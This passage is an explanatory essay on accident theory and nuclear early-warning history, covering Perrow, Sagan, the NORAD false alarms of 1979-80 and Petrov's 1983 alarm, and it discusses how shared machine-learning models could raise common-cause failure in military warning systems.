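# Tightly coupled AI-dependent systems and the risk of miscalculation between great powers

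## Why small faults spread in tightly coupled systems

Armed forces, stock exchanges, power grids and communication networks increasingly rely on automated systems, a growing number of which use artificial intelligence. They also rely on one another. A radar network needs electricity, a command post needs commercial fibre and satellites, and a program that sorts intelligence needs data that other programs have already sorted. This worries people who study the risk of war between great powers, because a fault in one system can reach many others before anyone understands it, and a rival watching from outside may mistake the result for a sign of hostile intent.

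Suppose two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a standoff over an island. A contractor sends out a faulty update to the software that merges A's coastal radar and satellite data, and part of the picture goes blank. A second program, which detects electronic attacks, classifies the gap as jamming because most gaps of that shape in its training data came from jamming. Under A's standing rules, a jamming report raises the readiness of air defences and sends bombers to scattered airfields. Analysts in B see the bombers move. B's software rates the movement as a likely preparation for attack, and B's commanders, who think they have only minutes to act, put missile units on alert. A's satellites detect the missile units, and the officers in A who had doubted the jamming report now believe it. Both sides have raised their readiness without anyone lying or breaking a rule, and the only initial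 fault was the update.

If either government now attacks, it will have made a miscalculation, which is a decision to fight or escalate based on a wrong belief about what the other side is doing, intends or will do. The escalation that leads to it may be inadvertent, resulting from deliberate acts whose effect on the other side nobody intended or foresaw, such as A's scattering of its bombers. It may also be accidental, resulting from an event that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. If the bad update had itself fired a missile at one of B's patrol planes, the escalation would have been accidental. Better locks on weapons reduce accidental escalation, but they don't stop a general from moving bombers on purpose.

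### Complexity and coupling

The best-known explanation of how small faults grow comes from Charles Perrow, an American sociologist. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and Perrow wrote a paper on what had gone wrong. He recalled in *Normal Accidents*, an essay in The Montreal Review, that he quickly attributed the accident to the complexity of the plant's organisation and its tight internal connections, two factors nobody had explored. He published a book of the same name in 1984.

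Perrow placed systems on two scales. One is interactive complexity, the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow's encyclopedia article on his theory, gives the example of a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one part of the process to warm another. A fault in one part can then show up in another that seems unrelated. On an assembly line, by contrast, a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end.

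In a tightly coupled system, the parts affect one another quickly, with little slack, delay or room for substitution. A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can isolate the break once a wall fails, but it is simple enough that everyone understands what happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a dean can find a stand-in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision the following week. Perrow charted systems by complexity and coupling, and placed nuclear plants, aircraft and military early warning in the corner where both are high.

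The two combined at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that sent water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had earlier left the valves on their pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open, while a control room light indicated that it had shut. This all happened within the first minute. According to Perrow, three of the four failures had occurred before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own.

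The operators faced all four at once, and their instruments gave readings that were correct but misleading. Steam had formed where the designers had not expected it, so a gauge showed plenty of water while the reactor was losing it. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water, which made things worse. Over half of the core melted. About two hours in, someone who had just arrived worked out what was happening. Perrow thought that otherwise the whole core could have melted and breached the containment building.

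Perrow used the term "normal accident" for an accident caused by several small failures interacting in a complex, tightly coupled system. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, even if they are rare.

Safeguards cannot cover every way a system can fail. Perrow started from the fact that anything can fail, including the design, equipment, procedures, operators and surroundings. Engineers add alarms and backups for the failures they can imagine, but they cannot imagine every combination. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million possible trios, too many to write a procedure for each. In a loosely coupled system people have time to work out what is going wrong, but in a tightly coupled one the fault spreads before they finish.

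Perrow also saw a conflict over who should control such systems. Tight coupling requires central control because events move fast and only the people at the top see the whole, while complexity requires local control because only the people next to the equipment can make sense of an odd small failure. He knew of no clear way to have both, short of a massive redesign that would make the system much less efficient. Where a system could kill hundreds of people at once, he wanted societies to abandon it, scale it back sharply, or rebuild it with simpler links and more slack.

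Perrow did not count the Challenger disaster, Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Exxon Valdez oil spill as normal accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in each. He later narrowed his theory further. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the year 2000 date would bring one another down. There were plenty of failures, but they did not spread, and Perrow conceded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He now said his theory suited single hard-wired systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, which might be only loosely tied to each other.

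That concession applies to the story of A and B, in which the trouble crosses several systems with different owners. It is a real reason to doubt long chains of this kind, though physicists have since modelled how failures can pass back and forth between networks that depend on one another. A bad update in the middle of a crisis also comes without warning, whereas everyone knew the date of the year-2000 problem years ahead, and engineers around the world spent those years making repairs and then watched for trouble.

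### The high-reliability reply

Other researchers thought that Perrow had looked only at failures. Some organisations seemed to avoid the accidents he considered inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes one of them, the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier, where crews land jets on a short, moving runway close to fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are about twenty years old, and nearly all of them leave within about forty months. Under these conditions, one would expect frequent accidents.

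A carrier stops a landing jet with a cable, and crews must set four separate engines for the weight and speed of each aircraft. Too heavy a setting can tear out the tailhook, and too light a setting can let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. The USS Enterprise made its 250,000th such landing while the researchers were aboard in April 1987, by which point its crews had made about a million individual settings. There was no recorded case of the ship losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

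Rochlin and colleagues attribute this more to habits than to equipment. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand, and up to a dozen people around the ship might be listening as the crew called out the settings. Experienced crew members listened mainly for anything that did not fit. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations at once, and superiors would not punish him for being wrong. This partly solves Perrow's bind, because a strict hierarchy hands control to the people nearest the trouble when events move fast.

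The record was slightly worse than the headline figure. Senior deck personnel guessed that six or seven serious setting errors had happened across the American fleet in twenty years, and the Navy kept no record of wrong settings that someone corrected in time. The Enterprise had also recently run aground on a rock off San Diego, perhaps partly because of an unusually demanding exercise. Karlene Roberts, one of the three researchers, later wrote in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units they had studied were parts of larger organisations and did not necessarily represent the whole.

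Perrow's side drew its evidence from accidents, while the high-reliability side studied systems that had avoided them. Both chose their cases by outcome, which makes it hard to identify causes. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), writing as engineers in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, complained that neither side had a systematic way to settle the dispute. For example, it is unclear whether a plane crash proves Perrow right or the long fall in the number of crashes proves him wrong.

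They also objected that Perrow's chart puts commercial aircraft in the most dangerous corner, even though aircraft have very few accidents, while mining, which he rated as fairly loosely coupled, has always killed a lot of people. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were partly by how often they failed, which would make the theory partly circular.

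Leveson and colleagues also criticised the high-reliability school. They argue that air traffic control, one of that school's favourite examples, is not tightly coupled. Its designers divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers between them, and aircraft are kept far enough apart that a controller can notice a mistake and correct it. Aircraft carriers, at least in peacetime, can delay or divert planes. Perrow said much the same about air traffic, which in his view became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were feasible. The two sides hardly disagree that safe organisations often have deliberately built-in slack, which makes them slower or more expensive to run.

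This makes coupling a choice, but military competition can make looser coupling risky. A state that builds delay into its air defences may lose to one that does not, whereas an airline gains nothing if a rival's planes fly closer together. Carrier crews also learn from hundreds of real landings, each with an immediate result, but nobody can get that kind of practice with nuclear attacks. And when software takes over the listening and cross-checking, an armed force may lose the dozen people who would have noticed that something was wrong. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop their software than on either complexity or culture.

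### Sagan and the nuclear record

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, extended the debate to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined American nuclear command and control, meaning the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. He expected it to be a hard test for pessimists because the American military was highly professional and under firm civilian control. If the problems existed there, they would probably be worse elsewhere.

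Nuclear forces are necessarily complex and deliberately tightly coupled, because they must be able to retaliate while under attack. This coupling tightened over time. As Sagan recounted in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Kenneth Waltz, Washington and Moscow had many hours to check a warning in the bomber era. Intercontinental missiles cut that to about thirty minutes in the 1960s, and submarines off the coasts cut it to less than ten in the 1970s. Paul Bracken, another scholar of nuclear command, called the move from loose to tight coupling between warning and response the greatest single change in nuclear forces in twenty years, as quoted in The New York Review of Books.

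Short warning times make it attractive to launch on warning, that is, to fire nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. They also strain strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. A government feels that pressure when it believes it must fire within minutes or lose its weapons on the ground, and a false alarm then becomes much more dangerous.

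Waltz, who thought the spread of nuclear weapons would make war less likely, argued that states will look after their weapons because they have every incentive to. Sagan replied that organisations rather than states handle the weapons, and that their members have careers, budgets and reputations to protect. In *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of his research, he named three conditions that limit nuclear safety. First, when complex organisations add safety devices, they often create hidden failures common to those devices. Second, tight coupling means that when one system fails, others quickly fail too. Third, organisations learn little from their near-accidents because people guard their own interests.

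His evidence came largely from the archives, and some of the most striking is from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and long-range missiles, put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test was on the schedule. No one in the organisations responsible had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the nine and misread the launch of the tenth. On 28 October, officers at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, received word that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. They learned that the report was false when no explosion followed. A radar operator had put in a test tape that simulated an attack. NORAD did not learn enough from the error to prevent further false alarms in 1979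 and 1980.

Thule, in Greenland, is the case that best supports Sagan's point about safeguards. The United States had built a radar station there to detect Soviet missiles. If the link to it went dead, officers would not know whether a cable had failed or a war had begun, so NORAD added sensors at the base to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 bomber armed with thermonuclear weapons circling overhead to see whether the base was still there. No one at headquarters seems to have asked what would happen if the bomber crashed and a weapon went off. The radar would have gone silent, the sensors would have signalled a nuclear blast, and the bomber's crew would not have answered the radio. One crash would therefore have caused all three checks to falsely indicate a Soviet attack.

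In January 1968, a B-52 on this duty crashed near the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan found that even after the crash, the Strategic Air Command kept planning to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure. Guards may fail together, each may leave the work to the others, and managers who feel protected may take more risks. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that this shows only that someone should think through how many guards to use, and that more guards might still bring a large benefit. He seems right. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system in *How a System Backfires*, adding guards one by one, and the results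 supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including guards failing together. Such a simulation shows that the mechanism can do harm, but not how often it does in practice.

The larger objection is that no accidental nuclear war has happened. Leveson and colleagues observed that the near-misses Sagan described can be read as luck or as the work of a robust system whose many layers held. In *A Limit to Safety*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Borrie (2014) sided with Sagan on the burden of proof. In Sagan's view, people who expect safety to last indefinitely should make their case without pointing to "a perfect safety record that never really existed".

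If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be about 45 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would be about 9 per cent. The absence of such a war so far is therefore evidence against very high estimates of the risk, but it is not enough to tell a risk of 1 per cent a year from one of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times smaller. Near-misses are better evidence because they at least show which safeguards failed and which held.

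### Three sensors and one shared fault

Thule is an extreme case of common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. The way engineers calculate reliability makes the size of this effect easy to underestimate.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1956 that people could build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by feeding the same information to several machines and accepting the majority result. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains that this gave engineers both a way to design for safety and a way to prove it on paper. If two parts each fail with a probability of 0.0001, and they fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. No laboratory could run a test long enough to confirm such a figure directly, and the calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

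Take three sensors that each give a false alarm in 1 per cent of trials, and a rule that commanders believe an attack is under way only if all three agree. If the sensors are independent, the chance of a false alarm from all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's errors come from a cause that hits all three together. The chance of that shared error is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The remaining errors are still independent, and they add only 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million. The total is about one in 2,000, or roughly 500 times worse. If each trial were an hour on watch, commanders who expected a unanimous false alarm about once in 114 years would get one about every twelve weeks.

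The numbers are invented, but they show which repairs help:

| Arrangement | Chance that all sensors err together |
|---|---|
| Three sensors, 1% error each, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three sensors, 1% error each, 5% of errors shared | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Four sensors, 1% error each, 5% of errors shared | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Three sensors, 1% error each, 1% of errors shared | about 1 in 10,000 |
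| Three sensors, 1% error each, all errors shared | 1 in 100 |

Adding a fourth sensor barely improves safety, but cutting the shared portion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent makes the arrangement five times safer. The three sensors in the bottom row amount to one sensor, but a commander would still see three green or three red lights and would probably feel three times as sure.

In practice, shared causes of failure tend to be ones nobody had listed. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over the Indian Ocean because the aircraft had flown through volcanic ash. Downer wrote that the industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. The loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996 is closer to the worry about AI. The software in its guidance computer could not handle a number that was too large,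 so the computer shut down and passed control to a backup. The backup was an identical computer running identical software, and it failed the same way a few milliseconds later. Copies of a program given the same input usually fail at the same moment, whereas copies of a mechanical part wear out at slightly different times.

None of these cases involved machine learning, but machine learning could raise the shared portion. If three military agencies each use AI to judge whether an object on a screen is a missile, and all three adapted their software from the same underlying model, they probably inherited the same blind spots. An unusual reflection that one system misclassifies will tend to be misclassified by the others. Separate models offer less protection than they seem to if their builders trained them on the same dataset. When that dataset contains no example of a new kind of civilian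 rocket, for instance, every model has to extrapolate, and they may well all produce the same answer. A shared cloud provider adds a different risk, because one outage or bad update can silence all three agencies together. In a crisis, a sudden silence can look like the start of an attack, as it would have at Thule.

The obvious remedy is to use different kinds of sensors, such as a satellite that detects the heat of a launch and a radar that detects the missile in flight. This works well as long as people, or separately built programs, interpret the two signals. If one AI model combines both feeds into a single assessment, the signals again share a possible cause of failure. This shared dependence may also be hard to spot. Two contractors can sell a defence ministry differently named products without mentioning that both rest on the same commercial model, so the ministry does not know whether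 its shared portion is 5 per cent or 50.

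## The false missile warnings at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

By 1979, America's missile warning network combined heat-sensing satellites with ground radars. Its weak point was the computers at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. On four days between November 1979 and June 1980, those computers sent other commands false signs of a large Soviet attack.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that four command posts had to agree on what a warning meant: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites, and the radars that detected submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four. The northern radars, which would track missiles fired from Soviet territory, sent data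 only to NORAD, whose computers passed on the results.

Officers handled doubtful signals through a series of telephone conferences. Duty officers began with a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and commands took first steps to protect their forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

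| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display for a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences were triggered by sensors detecting a real heat source or object, or by changes to the sensors. NORAD spokesmen guessed that equipment faults, a separate problem, produced false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980. The count of serious conferences is also slightly uncertain. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office review, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, wrote that same day in *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that the alarm had stayed below that level.

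### The test data of 9 November

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack, part of a test of NORAD's new computer system, got into the live warning display. The system automatically passed it on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. More than 200 of them seemed to come from submarines.

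Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a report to President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within sixty seconds, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that their direct feeds did not match NORAD's picture. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected none of the supposed submarine missiles. NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies after about a minute. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, which judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes of test data and eight minutes until NORAD's assessment, so the two accounts may refer to different steps.

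The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that NORAD had already launched ten fighters, and that the jet from which a president would direct a nuclear war had left Andrews Air Force Base without the president. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had gone to higher alert. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also writes that both forces were on full alert. Brown's account is probably more reliable. He gave it in a top-secret paper within two weeks of the event, and when bomber crews did start their engines the following June, he told Carter so.

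A well-known story about this alarm probably describes the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to 9 November, but Kimball dates them to 3 June, which fits better because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the screens showed 200 missiles and then 2,020.

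Investigators never confirmed newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure (Hartinger, 1980). He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing new software, but did not get the money. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test site.

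### Moscow's protest

Four days after the alarm, the Soviet ambassador delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Secretary of State Vance passed it to Carter that evening (Vance, 1979). Brezhnev wrote that such errors must be excluded, "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had informed Carter or his defence secretary at the time. He wrote that the world could be on the brink without American leaders knowing it.

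American officials were unsure whether Moscow's reaction was fear or propaganda. NATO was then debating new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and Washington did not want Moscow to cast doubt on American control of them. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) assured the allies that all commands had identified the data as false in less than six minutes. In a 1979 State Department memo, Marshall Shulman, the department's adviser on Soviet policy, objected to the suspicion of Moscow's motives. He asked whether Washington wouldn't be concerned if a similar false alert in the Soviet Union scrambled a dozen planes. He also wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

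The hard-liners prevailed, and on 4 December an American official delivered a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. The Soviet side answered that it had acted out of a "profound and natural concern". According to the National Security Archive, it is not clear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alarm itself or only read about it in the American press. The difference matters for the risk of miscalculation, because a Soviet officer who saw the aircraft take off could not have known about the test data. When journalists later asked a Pentagon official whether an American alert could trigger a Soviet one, and so on in a chain, he replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

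### The failed chip of June 1980

The false alarms in the summer of 1980 came from a machine that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to prove that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong because their own screens received data by another route, and they had no display of what they were sending to the other command posts.

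The fault gave a brief early sign on 28 May. For six seconds a screen at the Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles, and one at the reserve centre showed 9,000. NORAD began to investigate but had not found the cause when the fault returned six days later. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, together with Hart and Goldwater's account, gives this sequence for 3 June:

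| Minutes after first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command: 2 submarine missiles, soon 200 | Its staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| Under 2 | Strategic Air Command's display cleared a little later | Bomber and tanker crews ran to their aircraft and started engines, then shut them down but stayed aboard |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command: 2,020 missiles from Soviet territory | Command posts looked for the source |
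| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | Duty officer called a missile display conference |
| Soon after | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having already landed | Duty officer called a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | | Conference ended |
| 33 | | Strategic Air Command ended its alert |

The president's command aircraft taxied into position at Andrews and held there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer had called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedure, such a conference also sent the Pacific command aircraft to prepare for takeoff. That aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours. The tight coupling here was in a procedure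 rather than a machine, since a step meant to calm things down moved forces. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), also records that during the conference the Atlantic command wrongly reported signs of submarine missiles.

Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. They were fortunate to have the last two clues, which had been missing on 9 November 1979, when a planned scenario, built to look real, appeared at several commands at once. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how closely that scenario resembled an all-out strike. The direct feeds from the sensors were therefore by far the best evidence that the November attack was false.

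After 3 June, NORAD installed a software trap to catch the error, then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June. The Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6, and the reserve centre's 2,020. The trap did not stop the false messages, and bomber crews again started their engines. NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the displays, and the bomber alert ended after seventeen minutes.

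NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Engineers gave the filler message a new format that could not be mistaken for an attack and installed a screen that let NORAD's staff see what they were sending. The command posts kept a voice line open. The Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, in most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first. This check took a little time and made the system somewhat less tightly coupled.

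### Did the checks work?

Brown concluded from the November alarm that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". Hart and Goldwater took much the same view of what happened in June, finding that the electronics had produced false data but people had judged it correctly and prevented anything irreversible. They also defended starting the bombers' engines as prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape a real attack and an order to start engines is many steps away from an order to strike.

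Sagan thought this missed how poorly the organisations had learned. In November 1979 Brown told Carter that the possibility of another such incident "has been eliminated", because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. Test data passed as real twice the following March. On the 5th, a radar computer on the West Coast processed a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test that all the commands had known about for 72 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that a general was monitoring both tests. Eight days after the second error, Hartinger wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

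The March errors can also support the official side. Because of the new precautions, everyone involved recognised the mistakes at once, and no forces reacted. The June alarms had a different cause from November's, so the same repair did not fail each time. But the trap installed after 3 June failed three days later to catch the fault it was meant for. Brown himself told Carter afterwards that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system" and that he considered the situation very serious. In July he reported that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark.

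The record supports Brown's view that people could recognise these particular errors in peacetime, because they did so every time. It also supports Sagan's view that NORAD could not predict its next error. The auditors leaned towards Sagan's more worried view. They wrote in 1981 that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO (1985) testified that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

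Sagan also argued that the outcome might have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension. The dates make this a realistic concern. In mid-March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected path of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Had the chip failed that night, satellites would have detected real launches while the screens showed false ones, and officers would have lost their strongest reason to doubt the warning.

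### How much an alarm should change a commander's mind

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Odom joined a conference call about a West Coast radar that had reported a submarine-launched missile heading for the sea off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described the chill of hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. No second radar confirmed the missile, and the predicted time of impact passed.

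High confidence in a sensor is different from high confidence that an attack is under way. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability on new evidence, connects the two:

chance of attack after an alarm = (D × P) ÷ (D × P + F × (1 − P))

D is the chance that the system detects a real attack, F is the chance of a false alarm in a given hour, and P is the chance of an attack in that hour before anyone sees the alarm. Suppose that D is 99 per cent and F is one in 10,000, which means one false alarm about every fourteen months. In a quiet period, let P be one in ten million. Then

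(0.99 × 0.0000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. The alarm has made an attack nearly 10,000 times more likely, but it is still almost certainly false. If a severe crisis raises P to one in a thousand, the same alarm from the same machine means a 91 per cent chance of attack.

A second sensor changes the result again, as long as its errors are independent of the first:

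| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | If the second sensor stays silent | If the second sensor also gives an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% | over 99.99% |

These numbers are invented, and a one in a thousand chance of attack per hour is extreme, since it amounts to more than 2 per cent per day. NORAD's actual record was worse than the example in one respect, with four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months, or about one every 3,300 hours. At that rate, a single alarm in the severe crisis would mean about a 76 per cent chance of attack.

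The table helps explain why officers stayed calm in 1979. Wright notes that low tension made them sceptical from the start, and the lack of any launch detection by satellites then made an attack seem even less likely. In the table's severe crisis, the same lack of detection would still leave a 9 per cent chance of attack, with perhaps ten minutes to decide. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, had to judge an alarm at a much tenser time in 1983.

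Nobody can measure how likely an attack was before the alarm. Commanders have to estimate it from the news, intelligence and their own fears, so two careful people could look at the same screen and reasonably disagree. American war plans at the time had recently gained an option to launch missiles while under attack. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that Odom opposed relying on this option because he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough".

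### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

None of these alarms involved machine learning, and most of the failures lay in how computers stored or sent data rather than in how they recognised missiles. The October radar alarm was closer to a recognition failure. Hart and Goldwater attributed it to an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, had thought this explanation less likely, partly because the software was supposed to tell falling objects from missiles. A model trained on many thousands of such objects might well do this better. It could also learn from plenty of real missile tests, since the satellites of 1980 already compared new heat signals with those of earlier Soviet launches.

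The model would have no real examples of a nuclear missile attack on the United States to learn from, because there has never been one. Developers would have to simulate attacks, and the model would learn to recognise what the simulation's designers thought an attack would look like. It might miss a real attack that looked different. It might also be very confident that a simulation was a real attack if the simulation leaked into the live system, as happened on 9 November 1979, because it would closely match the only attacks in the model's training data.

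The lack of real cases also makes the model hard to test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, developers would need to run about 300 simulated attacks without a miss. The false alarm rate is easier to measure, but showing that it is below one in 10,000 hours still takes about 30,000 hours without a false alarm, or nearly three and a half years. A substantial update to the model would call much of that evidence into question, as would a crisis, when both sides move forces in ways that are rare in peacetime data.

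The percentage on the screen could mislead as well. Developers often train a model on data in which a rare event is far more common than in real use, because a model trained on the real proportion can score well by never predicting the event. Suppose half of the training examples were attacks. After an alarm, a model with the error rates in the Bayes example would then report a 99.99 per cent chance of attack, when the right figure in a quiet hour is 0.1 per cent. Engineers can correct for this, but only if someone supplies an estimate of how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the software derives that estimate from news and intelligence, a rumour of war could raise the percentage on the screen even though no sensor had detected anything new.

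An officer might then accept the number because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If the model gave many false alarms, officers might instead ignore a real one, a danger that Brown worried about in 1980. It would be safer to use machine learning to look for signs that the warning system itself has failed, such as missile counts that jump at random or differ between command posts. Officers would still need to see the separate feeds. In June 1980 they could see that the Pentagon's screen showed 6 missiles while the reserve centre's showed 2,020, a difference that a single combined score might have hidden.

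## Soviet missile warning and the war scare of 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the bunker's computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more, as Sweeney (2022) recounts in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*. The alarm came at a bad time, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace on 1 September, killing 269 people, and NATO was about to base new American missiles in Western Europe.

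The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), had been on duty for only about a year. America's heat-sensing satellites could detect a launch anywhere on Earth, as *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) explains. Soviet designers did not yet have sensors good enough to look straight down at the planet's bright surface, so they used elongated orbits that rose almost 40,000 kilometres above the northern hemisphere. From there, the satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would show up as a bright point against black space.

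At that angle, however, high clouds can reflect sunlight into the sensor. On 26 September, three days after the equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up in a way that produced such reflections, and the computer misidentified them as rocket exhaust. Engineers later compared Oko's images with those from a satellite in a different orbit, since the same reflection seldom reaches both sensors. Even so, Podvig (2002) judged in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the system could detect a massive attack but was not reliable for detecting individual launches.

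### What Petrov's decision proves

Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them that the alarm was false. Contradicting the alarm took courage, and it was necessary because the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, so his silence would have left it uncorrected. A popular version that The Conversation published wrongly credits him with breaking protocol by not informing his superiors at all.

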